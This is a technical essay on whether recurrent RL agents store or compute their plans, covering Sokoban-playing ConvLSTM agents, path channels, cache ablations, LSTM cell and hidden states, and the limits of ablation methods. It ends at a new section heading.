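A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state has the same layout as the board. In a DRC agent, each layer has 32 hidden-state numbers and 32 cell-state numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so it forms a map of the board. The network updates each square by combining the values at that square and its eight neighbours, using 3-by-3 grids of weights, called kernels, that are the same for every square.

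The version that researchers have studied most, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the stack for three ticks per observation. If $f$ is one pass through the stack and $i_t$ is the encoded board, the state after step $t$ is

$$s_t = f\big(f(f(s_{t-1},\, i_t),\, i_t),\, i_t\big).$$

The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, so the agent has $3 \times 3 = 9$ layers of processing before each move. On a 10-by-10 board, its state contains $3 \times 64 \times 100 = 19{,}200$ numbers. A small network reads the top layer after the last tick and chooses the move.

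Information travels only one square per layer, except through a shortcut that sends each channel's average and maximum to the whole board. Nine layers may not be enough to trace a long path, so the agent benefits if it can resume at the next step where it stopped.

Guez and colleagues found that the agent solves more levels if it receives "thinking steps" at the start, during which it sees the same board repeatedly and its moves have no effect. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7%, and that the benefit shrinks slightly beyond 16. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gain for ten steps. The agent learns nothing new about the board while it thinks, so the gain must come from further processing. But each thinking step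 can build on the previous one only because the state carries partial results forward.

### Reading the plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, was the first study to decode and alter the agent's plan. It used two linear probes for each square. One predicted whether the agent would step onto the square again and from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. The possible outputs of each probe were the four directions and "never".

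Each probe received only the 32 cell-state numbers at its own square in one layer, so it had $5 \times 32 = 160$ weights and little capacity to plan by itself. These probes predicted the agent's later behaviour far better than probes that received the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares improved the predictions only slightly, so the plan for a square is mostly located at that square.

To watch the plan develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of each of 1,000 episodes. The probes' predictions improved over these ticks. In the examples they examined, paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a path that turned out to be blocked.

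They then tested whether the agent used the plan. They built 400 small levels, each with a short route and a long one. In half the levels the agent had to walk the route, and in the other half it had to push a box along it. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state at squares on the short route, and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90–99% of the walking levels and 56–81% of the box levels. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 28–34% and 4–32%, respectively. So the decoded plan guides the agent's behaviour and is not just a trace that a probe can read but the network ignores.

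Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they edited the state to change the probe's prediction for a box, the agent pushed the box in the new direction 49% of the time. Some of the failures came from directions that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. For the agent's own movements, the two rates were 7% and 21%, so the plan for the boxes matters most on these levels.

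When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed and followed a better one. This suggests that the agent can recompute its plan from the board. However, the researchers had changed the state only at the current square of the box or the agent. The other squares still held parts of the old plan, so the agent may have used those to restore the missing part.

### Walking in circles

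The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to exactly the same board, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on levels of medium difficulty, most of them beginning in the first five steps, and concluded that the agent was usually using them as time to plan.

Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. The plan for the boxes also improved faster during cycles. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100%, rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching steps outside cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves as it originally had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

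These cycles show why an agent can need a recurrent state even if it sees the whole board. The board is identical before and after a cycle, so an agent that applied a fixed rule to the board alone would repeat the cycle forever unless it chose its moves partly at random. The DRC agent leaves the cycle because its plan has advanced in the meantime. Its next move therefore depends on the past as well as on the current board, which counts as memory under the behavioural measure of Dann and colleagues, even though the agent has not had to remember anything about the board.

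### Path channels

Probes show that the plan exists but not how the agent makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined all 96 channels of the hidden state, 32 in each layer, and the kernels that connect them. (Bush and colleagues had read the cell state, and which of the two LSTM vectors carries the plan is a separate question.)

The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Of these, 20 mark where boxes will move, 10 mark where the agent will move, and 29 combine several directions. For example, a strong value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. The other 37 channels consist of 8 for the agent's next move, 8 for the positions of targets and other objects, and 21 that they could not interpret.

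The agent builds a path by extending fragments. The encoder, which processes the board first, marks squares near boxes and targets. Kernels then extend each mark to the next square in the same direction, forward from a box and backward from a target. Other kernels turn the path, but they have smaller weights, so the path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Negative signals from walls and targets stop the path from going too far.

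As a simplified example, suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 7, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. The encoder marks both ends of this path, and each update extends both marked fragments by one square.

| Updates so far | Marked squares if the state carries over | Marked squares if the analyst clears the state before each update |
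|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6 | 1, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |

The path is complete after two updates if the state is carried over. Otherwise, every update repeats the work of the first, so the two fragments never join, even though the corridor stays in view.

The same kernels also remove bad paths. A negative value at a dead end spreads back along the path and weakens it square by square. If several directions remain possible at one square, their channels inhibit one another until only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

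In their earlier study, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by comparing the values of several plans, because they could not find a representation of those values. The later account locates the values in the path channels. A path's activation marks where a box will go, and the strength of that activation determines whether the path is chosen over the alternatives.

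The agent may plan to push one box right through a square and later push another box down through the same square. If both moves were in channels that inhibit each other, the first would suppress the second. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that the agent keeps the later move in a long-term channel, which is outside this competition. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and long-term ones roughly steps 10 to 50. Once the first box has moved, the "down" move passes from the long-term channel to a short-term one, mainly through a gate that controls how much new content enters the cell state. This resembles how the monkeys moved remembered places between subspaces when they had to reverse a sequence, except that the agent never observed the move it is keeping.

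### Replacing what the channels carried over

To measure how much the agent relies on its earlier work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used what they call a single-step cache ablation. Let $F$ be a full step of three ticks and $x_{t-1}$ the previous board. They ran the agent on that board from a state of zeros, which gives a fresh state

$$\hat{s}_{t-1} = F(0,\, x_{t-1}).$$

They then overwrote a chosen group of channels with their values from the fresh state. If $P$ selects those channels, the agent continues from

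$$\tilde{s}_{t-1} = s_{t-1} + P\,(\hat{s}_{t-1} - s_{t-1}).$$

The chosen channels therefore contain what they would have contained if the level had started one step ago. They lose the results of all earlier steps but keep one step of planning. The weights don't change, so the channels can still process whatever they receive next as they did before.

| Channels overwritten | Number | Relative loss in solve rate | Approximate loss in percentage points | Approximate share of levels still solved |
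|---|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 44 | 32% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 8 | 69% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 32 | 45% |

The researchers report each loss as a percentage of the original network's solve rate, not in percentage points. For example, they give a drop of 100% for another ablation, which left the agent unable to solve any level. The last two columns convert the losses using the agent's 76.6% solve rate on medium levels in the 2024 study. The conversion is rough because the two studies may not have used exactly the same levels.

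The comparison between the two groups of 37 is the most informative because it holds the number of channels constant. Overwriting random path channels did about four times as much damage as overwriting the others. If the damage were proportional to the number of path channels overwritten, overwriting 37 of the 59 would cause a loss of $57.6 \times 37/59 \approx 36\%$. The actual loss was slightly larger, so there is no sign that the remaining 22 path channels compensated for the overwritten ones. However, part of the damage may have come from conflict, since the agent then had a mature plan in some channels and a beginner's plan in others.

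The experiment separates channels that carry the plan from channels that mostly don't. It was not designed to separate memory from computation, and it measures only one kind of performance. Showing a double dissociation between memory and computation would require a second task that relies on the other function.

### The case for calling the plan memory

The strongest argument for memory is that the agent solves fewer than half as many levels after the ablation, which removes only what the path channels carried over from earlier steps. The agent still has the same weights, sees the same board and has the same number of ticks before its next move. If a part of the state matters because of what it has kept, it is reasonable to call that part a memory.

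A second experiment shows that the agent's state can hold information that the board doesn't determine. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues built a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and started the agent with both routes partly drawn in its state. The agent chose the longer route when each was two squares short of completion, but chose the shorter one when the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two. The board was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the state already contained. The researchers had put the routes there by hand, but an agent partway through planning is in a similar position.

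The long-term channels fit this reading best, because they store a move for later while the agent works on something else. They also fit the view that memory is kept separate, since the competition among short-term channels doesn't affect them.

### The case for calling it computation

The whole plan follows from the board, which the agent can still see. The ablation removed work the agent had already done, but any facts about the level were ones the agent could look up again. With all 59 path channels overwritten, the agent still solved about 42% as many levels as before, which suggests that it can often rebuild enough of the plan in time.

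Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no recurrent state and processes each board from scratch, and found a plan in it that affected its moves. It solved 97.9% of the levels in an easier set, close to the DRC agent's 99.3%, which shows that an agent can plan many levels afresh at every step. On medium levels, the ResNet solved 59.4% and the DRC agent 76.6%, although the ResNet had more than twice as many parameters. This gap doesn't measure the value of carrying a plan over, because the two networks differ in many ways.

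The dynamics also make it hard to find a moment when the path channels only store values, because the next update extends, prunes and compares them. This is partly true even of the long-term channels. When the researchers changed a negative value at one square to a positive one, the value no longer weakened the next square of the path in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones. So the long-term channels still take part in pruning, though not in the competition.

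The same kernels also both maintain a path and extend it. On boards much larger than those in training, the plan fades before it reaches the target. Multiplying the kernels that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2 preserved the plan for longer and let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, whereas it had previously failed beyond 15 by 15. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40-by-40 level, the plan became stuck in a loop and the agent could no longer backtrack to revise it.

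Retention and extension may still be separable in the weights. In a kernel that connects a channel to itself, the central weight keeps a square's value in place, while the eight outer weights pass it to neighbouring squares. An analyst could weaken the central weights to damage retention, or the outer weights to damage extension, much as changing either $\lambda$ or $g$ damages one function in the tiger problem. In practice, a path also passes between channels and layers, and many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the weights would divide less neatly between the two functions.

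The researchers describe the channels in both ways. In the 2025 paper, they conclude from the ablation that the computations needed for long-term planning are "primarily carried out within the identified path channels". A later version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), describes the network as storing its future moves in those channels. The ablation supports the storage description more directly, because it deliberately preserves one step of computation and removes only what is older. The evidence that the channels also compute comes mainly from the kernels.

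### Plans as cached results

Computer scientists call storing a result to avoid working it out again caching. Someone who has calculated that $17 \times 24 = 408$ can write the answer down and reuse it. If they lose the note, they can recover the answer by spending time on the multiplication again. The cognitive scientists Ishita Dasgupta and Samuel Gershman apply this idea to the mind by treating memory as a computational resource.

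On this account, the two readings of the Sokoban plan are compatible. The plan is a product of computation, and keeping it is a use of memory that saves the agent from planning again. The account also explains how losing the plan can hurt the agent even when the board is still visible. Replanning takes time, and the agent has to move after three ticks whether or not its plan is ready. If it pushes a box too soon, it may make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues saw this in levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps. Without those steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

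This suggests a test that would go further than the ablation. An analyst could overwrite the path channels once, in the middle of a level, and then give the agent thinking steps before its next move. The analyst would compare this agent with an undamaged one given the same thinking steps, since these help the undamaged agent too. If the solve rates became equal, the erased content would count as recomputable under the criterion that the network's own update restores it. If a gap remained, the state would have held something that the agent could not rebuild from the board. The agent's weights are public in the repository *Trained learned planners*, so other researchers could run this test.

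The analyst should also check whether the agent returns to the same route. When two routes are equally good, the agent might rebuild a working plan but choose the other route. It would then be able to recompute a solution to the level, but not its original choice of route. This distinction doesn't arise for a cached multiplication, because the answer is always 408.

Path channels also differ from a typical cache, which keeps a finished result unchanged until it is used, because they often hold an unfinished result that the next tick changes. The agent also has to revise its plan when the board changes, and Bush and colleagues give examples in which it did so after walls appeared or disappeared during a level. In these respects, the path channels are more like rough work on paper than a stored answer.

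This makes it difficult to assign the path channels to either memory or computation. All 59 could go in the memory subspace, because the agent relies on their history. But most of the machinery for extending and choosing paths connects those same channels, so the computation subspace would be left with little of the planning. Putting them in the computation subspace instead would leave the memory subspace without the content whose loss does the most damage. The division between path channels and the rest is real and useful, but it is based on subject matter, separating channels that concern future paths from those that concern objects or the next move.

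### One game with nothing hidden

The account of path channels comes from a single game. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found similar path channels and kernels in four more DRC agents trained from different random weights, so the arrangement is not an accident of one training run. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

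The explanation also leaves out how the agent decides when to switch boxes, and why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its whole plan. Some of the missing steps may involve the 21 unlabeled channels.

The network's design probably makes the plan unusually easy to find. A ConvLSTM has a separate set of numbers for each square, and Sokoban's rules are local, so a path can appear in the state as a line of marked squares. A standard LSTM has no such map, and its plan could be spread over all its units. Local connections also mean that the agent has to build long paths gradually, so it helps to carry unfinished ones from step to step. A network that could connect distant squares in one update might have less to carry over.

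Most importantly for separating memory from computation, Sokoban hides almost nothing from the agent. Suppose a level went dark after ten steps and the agent had to finish it from memory. The path channels might contain exactly the same values as before, but the agent could no longer rebuild them from the board. If it had kept no other record of the walls, its marked paths would be the only evidence of where a box could go. The same activations would now store information the agent could not recompute, even though the network had not changed.

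## Whether the LSTM's cell state stores while its hidden state computes

The Sokoban agents consist of LSTM layers, each with a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$. The inventors of the LSTM named its basic unit a "memory cell", which suggests that $c$ stores and $h$ computes. If trained networks worked this way, an analyst would not have to search for a memory subspace, because $c$ would already be one.

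### The equations and their history

By convention $o_t$ stands for one of the LSTM's gates, so let $x_t$ be the current observation. The two vectors change as follows:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. The candidate $g_t$ is the new content on offer, and the network computes it from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. It computes the three gates from the same two vectors, for example $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$, where $\sigma$ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the squashed cell state appears in $h_t$. A unit with $f = 1$ and $i = 0$ keeps its value exactly. With $f = 0$ and $i = 1$ it replaces its value, and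 with both at 1 it adds the candidate to what it already has.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed the cell to keep the error signal from fading during training. A learning algorithm sends this signal back through the steps to determine which earlier inputs mattered. In a simple recurrent network, each step back multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the activation function. The slope of the logistic function $\sigma$ is at most 0.25, so even with a weight of 2, the signal shrinks by at least half at each step. After 20 steps, less than a millionth remains, and the network learns almost nothing from an input that far back. The cell is a linear unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1, so neither the error signal nor the stored value fades.

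The input weight of such a unit still has to let in a useful observation and then keep out irrelevant ones, so training pushes the weight in both directions. Similarly, the output weight must deliver the content when the network needs it and otherwise avoid disturbing other units. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added the input gate to solve the first problem and the output gate to solve the second. Their networks learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

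The 1997 cell had no forget gate, so its update was $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins pointed out in *Learning to Forget* (2000) that the cell state could grow without limit on a continuous stream of input until the network broke down. They added the forget gate so that a cell could learn to reset itself.

The gates therefore protect the cell from unwanted writing, but nothing in the design keeps computation out of it.

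### A counter in one cell

Suppose that a unit has to count the letter *a*, subtract one for each *b* and ignore *x*. It can do this with gates at their extreme values and the output gate fixed at 1:

| Step | Input | $f$ | $i$ | $g$ | $c$ | $h = \tanh(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | *x* | 1 | 0 | any | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | *a* | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 4 | *b* | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.76 |

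At step 2 the cell only stores. At step 3 the count becomes 2, and only the addition in the cell's update produces that value. The candidate supplies only the direction of the change, and $h$ is only a readout of the result, so the cell computes the count as well as storing it.

The hidden state is a poor place to keep such a count. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to 1, so you can tell from this unit's $h$ whether the count is above zero but not whether it is 10 or 11. Probing both vectors would recover large counts only from $c$. That would be good evidence that $c$ is the memory, but not that the computation happens elsewhere.

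Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that trained LSTMs count this way. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with 10 units to recognise strings made of a run of up to 100 *a*s followed by an equally long run of *b*s. The LSTM remained accurate up to runs of 256, and one of its cells visibly rose with each *a* and fell with each *b*. The GRU made mistakes even within the training range, accepting strings with one *b* too many once the runs were longer than 38. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

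The trained counter was imperfect because its gates never quite reached 0 or 1. If a cell adds 0.99 for each *a* but subtracts only 0.98 for each *b*, its value after 100 of each is 1 instead of 0, and the network accepts an extra *b*. The trained LSTM's errors were smaller, but beyond 256 it also began to accept one *b* too many.

### Counting without a separate cell

A GRU blends its old state with a candidate between −1 and 1, so its values can never leave that range, which explains why it counts badly. Exact counting depends on values that can grow, but it doesn't require a second vector. Weiss and colleagues point out that a simple recurrent network, which has only one state vector, can also count without limit if it replaces tanh with a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. One unit counts the *a*s, another counts the *b*s, and a classifier compares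 the totals. Such networks are hard to train, however.

Many tasks don't need an exact count. To judge whether a review is positive, a network needs only the approximate balance of positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors that track this balance in LSTMs, GRUs and two other designs that, like the GRU, have no separate cell state. On Yelp reviews, the GRU classified 95.8% correctly, slightly more than the LSTM. The simplest design reached only 93.0%, and its state oscillated. These results suggest that gates help with this task but a separate cell state doesn't.

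### Two units with opposite roles

The LSTM's architecture does not force $c$ to act as the memory either. The gates and the candidate, which determine what a cell keeps, depend on $h_{t-1}$, and the cell state can affect the output only through $h$. The cell state $c_t$ and the output gate together determine $h_t$, but the gate depends on $h_{t-1}$, so it can add information to $h_t$ that $c_t$ lacks.

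An LSTM's cell state can hold a value across steps or be recomputed at every step, as two single-unit LSTMs show. Both must remember the cue's colour in the maze task while the view is blank, using a positive value for red and a negative one for blue, and both have $o = 1$. The first has $f = 1$ and $i = 0$, so its cell keeps the value. The second has $f = 0$, $i = 1$ and $g_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$, so it discards its cell state at every step and recomputes it from $h$, settling at $c \approx 0.98$ and $h \approx 0.75$ for red. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM with its gates fixed as in the second reduces to a simple recurrent network.

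| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Colour decodes from $c$ | Yes | Yes |
| Colour decodes from $h$ | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst sets $c$ to zero between steps | Colour lost | Colour survives |
| Analyst sets $h$ to zero between steps | Colour survives | Colour lost |

Decoding gives the same result for both units, and only erasure distinguishes them. A trained LSTM can combine the two arrangements, because its gates can take any value between 0 and 1 and differ from unit to unit.

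### How much the hidden state contributes

Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, asked how much of an LSTM's performance depends on feeding $h$ back into the network. If the cell starts at zero, its value is a weighted sum of all past candidates:

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot g_j.$$

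Each weight is the input gate's value at the step when the candidate arrived, multiplied by the forget gate's value at every later step. In the counter, the weight is 1 for each *a* and *b* and 0 for *x*.

Levy and colleagues removed parts of the LSTM and trained each reduced version from scratch on four language tasks. Their measures included perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, and BLEU, which is higher when a translation is closer to a human one.

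| Version | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 38.2 |
| Candidate depends only on the current input | 80.5 | 37.8 |
| As above, with no output gate | 81.6 | 38.4 |
| Candidate and gates depend only on the current input | 83.3 | 37.0 |
| No gates and no cell | 140.9 | 26.5 |

In the fourth version, $h$ does not affect the next step, so $c$ is the entire recurrent state. This version performed almost as well as the full LSTM, while removing the cell made performance much worse. Levy and colleagues therefore call the cell's additive connection "the most important computational element in an LSTM", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cell only stores information.

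However, each version was a newly trained network, so the results show what is sufficient for these tasks, not how an ordinary LSTM uses its hidden state. The translation system also stacked several layers, so later layers could compute with the sums from earlier ones. None of the tasks required the network to make a plan and carry it out over a series of actions.

The linear recurrent unit, a relative of state-space models, has a similar restriction. Its recurrence is linear, and the mixing layers around it do the nonlinear computation. This separates nonlinear computation from the recurrence more cleanly than the LSTM does, but the recurrence can still do some computation, such as counting with a running sum. When these units are stacked, a higher layer's state can also hold results that lower layers have computed.

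### Cells that carry grammatical number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studies individual units in an LSTM trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy" even though "cars" is closer. The researchers silenced each of the network's 1,300 units in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

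Two units stood out. Silencing unit 988 lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to guessing, when the subject was singular and the noun between it and the verb was plural. Silencing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% when the subject was plural and the other noun was singular. Each unit mattered much less for subjects of the other number. This is a double dissociation between two memories, one for singular and one for plural, rather than between memory and computation.

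The gates of both units behaved much as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had intended. The input gate opened at the subject and then closed, and the forget gate stayed near 1 until the verb, so the cell state held the subject's number past the intervening noun. Other units also carried the number, but they switched to the most recent noun's number, so the network could handle easy sentences without units 776 and 988.

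The gates must open and close at the right times, and Lakretz and colleagues traced much of this control to unit 1150, whose activity rises between the subject and its verb and then drops sharply. Its connections to the two number units were exceptionally strong compared with the other recurrent connections into those units. They pushed the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which makes the cells keep their content.

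The apparent division between storage and computation here is between units, rather than between $c$ and $h$. The number units store a feature, and unit 1150 determines how long they keep it. Unit 1150 also stores information, because its own cell state records that a subject's verb has not yet appeared. It influences the other units through its hidden state, since their gates have no other access to it. Tracking the sentence in this circuit therefore involves both the cell state, which retains information, and the hidden state, which communicates it.

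### Plans in both vectors of the Sokoban agents

The Sokoban agents provide a test because the plans they carry between steps take computation to produce. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues decoded plans from the cell state $c$ and steered the agent by editing $c$. Taufeeque and colleagues read plans directly from individual channels of the hidden state $h$. When they edited the channels for box movements, the agent changed its next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the earlier probes. When they edited the channels for the agent's own movements, the rate was 53.2%, more than twice the probes' rate.

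These results are compatible, and neither shows that the plan is in only one vector. The hidden state is a gated copy of the cell state, so a plan in $c$ will usually also appear in $h$, and Taufeeque and colleagues observe that the two look very similar. Editing $c$ also changes $h$ at the next update, so successful steering through $c$ does not show that the agent normally relies on $c$ to keep its plan. The agents also differed, since one had trained for 250 million steps on a symbolic board and the other for 2 billion steps on an image of the board.

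Taufeeque and colleagues also ablated the two vectors separately. At the first tick of every step, they replaced one quantity in all three layers with its average. Replacing $c$ lowered the solve rate by 21%, and replacing the forget gate lowered it by only 2.7%. When they replaced $h$, the agent solved no levels. They conclude that most of the information from earlier updates travels through $h$.

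This is close to the second single-unit LSTM, in which the hidden state is the store. The agent's design may encourage this. Its output gate uses tanh instead of $\sigma$, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and can determine the sign of $h$. Even if $\tanh(c)$ stayed constant, the output gate could pass a plan from one hidden state to the next. The result may not carry over to a standard LSTM, where the output gate can shrink a value but not reverse its sign.

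The total failure without $h$ probably overstates how much of the agent's memory is in $h$. The agent starts every level with an empty state, and it still solved some levels when its path channels held only one step's worth of planning. Losing the earlier plan therefore can't explain why it solved nothing. An average over many boards is an unusual hidden state that contains faint traces of moves from other levels, so it may disrupt the agent's processing as well as removing its plan.

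### A fairer ablation of each vector

A better test would use realistic replacements, as the single-step cache ablation of the path channels did. The fresh state in that ablation supplies a $\hat c$ and an $\hat h$ that reflect only one step of planning. In separate runs, the agent would continue with $\hat c$ and its own $h$, with its own $c$ and $\hat h$, or with both fresh vectors. The analyst would replace the vectors in every layer at once, because the layers exchange hidden states and could otherwise restore the missing plan.

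| Where the agent keeps its older plan | Fresh $c$ only | Fresh $h$ only | Both fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| In $c$ | Large loss | Small loss | Large loss |
| In $h$ | Small loss | Large loss | Large loss |
| A full copy in each | Small loss | Small loss | Large loss |
| Different parts in each | Some loss | Some loss | Large loss |

This would locate the stored plan, but it would not test whether $h$ does the computing. Blocking $h$ just before the agent acts would impair every task, because $c$ affects the output only through $h$. The analyst would have to train an LSTM agent on both the recall and the route variants of the maze task, then replace $h$ between updates and let it form again. If $c$ stores and $h$ computes, replacing $c$ should impair recall but not route-finding, and replacing $h$ should impair route-finding but not recall.

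Even a simple LSTM counter would not show this split between storage in $c$ and computation in $h$. Replacing its $h$ between updates does no harm, but replacing its $c$ destroys the count, which the cell has both computed and stored.

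## What ablations show in agents that need their history

After part of its state is erased, a Sokoban agent can look at the board again and redo some of the lost computation. An agent that has to act on something it can no longer see cannot do this, so it is better suited to testing whether storage and computation are separable. Among several recent studies of such agents, one alters what the agent observes, one overwrites its whole memory, one compares separately trained designs, and one decodes positions from the state. None of these methods can establish how the state divides storage and computation.

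### Why a single loss proves little

Suppose an analyst overwrites a subspace in an agent that has learned the maze task. The agent's success at naming the colour falls from 95% to 60%, while its success at finding routes through a visible maze stays at 95%. Naming the colour may be more fragile than finding routes, so this result doesn't show that the subspace stores memories. If recall needs at least 80% of the state's normal precision and route-finding needs only 50%, an ablation that leaves 60% of that precision will impair recall but not route-finding, wherever in the state it occurs.

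A double dissociation rules out this explanation. Let $r$ be the amount of a shared resource, such as precision, that remains after an ablation. Let $A(r)$ and $B(r)$ be the success rates on two tasks, neither of which falls as $r$ rises. If the first ablation leaves a lower success rate on task A than the second does, it must also leave less of the resource:

$$A(r_1) < A(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; r_1 < r_2 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r_1) \le B(r_2).$$

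If the second ablation harms task B more than the first does, the tasks depend on at least two things that an analyst can damage separately.

A double dissociation can separate two memories rather than memory from computation, as Lakretz and colleagues found. It can also occur when both tasks use both subspaces. If recall gets 70% of its signal from one subspace and 30% from another, and route-finding gets the reverse, each ablation harms both tasks, but one more than the other. The two jobs are split only if each ablation leaves the other task nearly intact.

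### How ablations mislead

An agent may keep the colour in two places, so an analyst has to test combinations of parts as well as single parts. Twenty candidate parts already make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

An ablation can also put the network in a state it never reached in training. The tanh unit that stores red near 0.96 and blue near −0.96 averages zero over many episodes. Replacing its value with that average puts it at the unstable point between its two memories, and even slight noise then moves it to one of them. The agent behaves as if it remembered a colour, but the colour is wrong half the time. Using the unit's value from another episode avoids the unstable point. But if two units normally store the same colour, replacing the value of only one can leave them storing different colours, a combination that never occurred in training.

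Overlapping directions cause a different error. Suppose the state is $h = s\,u + d\,v$, where $s$ is the colour, $d$ is part of a half-finished route, and $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to each other. Removing everything along $u$ erases the colour, but it also removes the part of $v$ that points the same way. If a later stage of the network reads along $v$, it now receives

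$$d\,\sin^2\theta$$

instead of $d$. At 60 degrees it gets 75% of the route signal, and at 30 degrees only 25%. Route-finding would suffer from an ablation aimed at memory, even if the two variables had nothing to do with each other.

Finally, damaging a store can disrupt the computation that depends on it, because route-finding needs the colour as an input. The analyst can check for this by showing the cue again after the ablation. If the agent recovers, it had lost only an input; otherwise, the ablation damaged something that route-finding itself uses. Interrupting the computation can also destroy the memory, as happens in the single-unit LSTM that recomputes its stored colour at every step.

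### Paired games with and without hidden information

Wang and colleagues also show agents what they would otherwise have to remember. They use the POPGym Arcade benchmark to compare agents on fully and partially observed versions of ten base games, including Battleship, Minesweeper and Tetris. The two versions of each game have the same underlying rules, the same five actions and images of the same size.

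The benchmark's two main measures use $J$, the expected reward. Let $f$ be the memory model, $\pi$ the policy that acts on its output, $\mathcal{M}$ the fully observed game and $\mathcal{P}$ the partially observed one. The Observability Gap is the reward that an agent design loses when information is hidden:

$$\text{Gap} = J(f, \pi, \mathcal{M}) - J(f, \pi, \mathcal{P}).$$

The Memory Bias is the effect of adding a memory model to a game that doesn't need one:

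$$\text{Bias} = J(f, \pi, \mathcal{M}) - J(\pi, \mathcal{M}).$$

Combining the two definitions gives

$$J(f, \pi, \mathcal{P}) = J(\pi, \mathcal{M}) + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap},$$

so two designs can earn the same reward for different reasons. On the partially observed games, a gated delta network (a recent recurrent design) scored 0.469 and a simplified GRU scored 0.471. The gated delta network's Gap was 0.090 smaller, but its Bias was 0.091 more negative, so the differences cancelled out. Wang and colleagues infer that it was better at recovering hidden information but made the policy harder to learn. In two of the games, larger recurrent states tended to reduce the Gap, while adding more recurrent layers tended to worsen the Bias.

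The pairs measure the total drop in score from hiding information, which combines failures of memory and reasoning. In the easiest version of Navigator, a pathfinding game, an agent with a linear recurrent unit scored 0.91 with full observation and 0.44 without, a Gap of 0.47. This Gap could mean that the agent lost the map, or that it kept the map but couldn't plan a path on it without seeing it.

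The researchers trained separate agents on the two versions, so the Gap also reflects differences in how easily agents learn each one. On the hardest version of Battleship, the same design scored 0.47 with full observation and 0.60 without, a Gap of −0.13. Having to infer hidden information cannot by itself improve performance, so something else must have differed between the two training runs.

### Credit for irrelevant history

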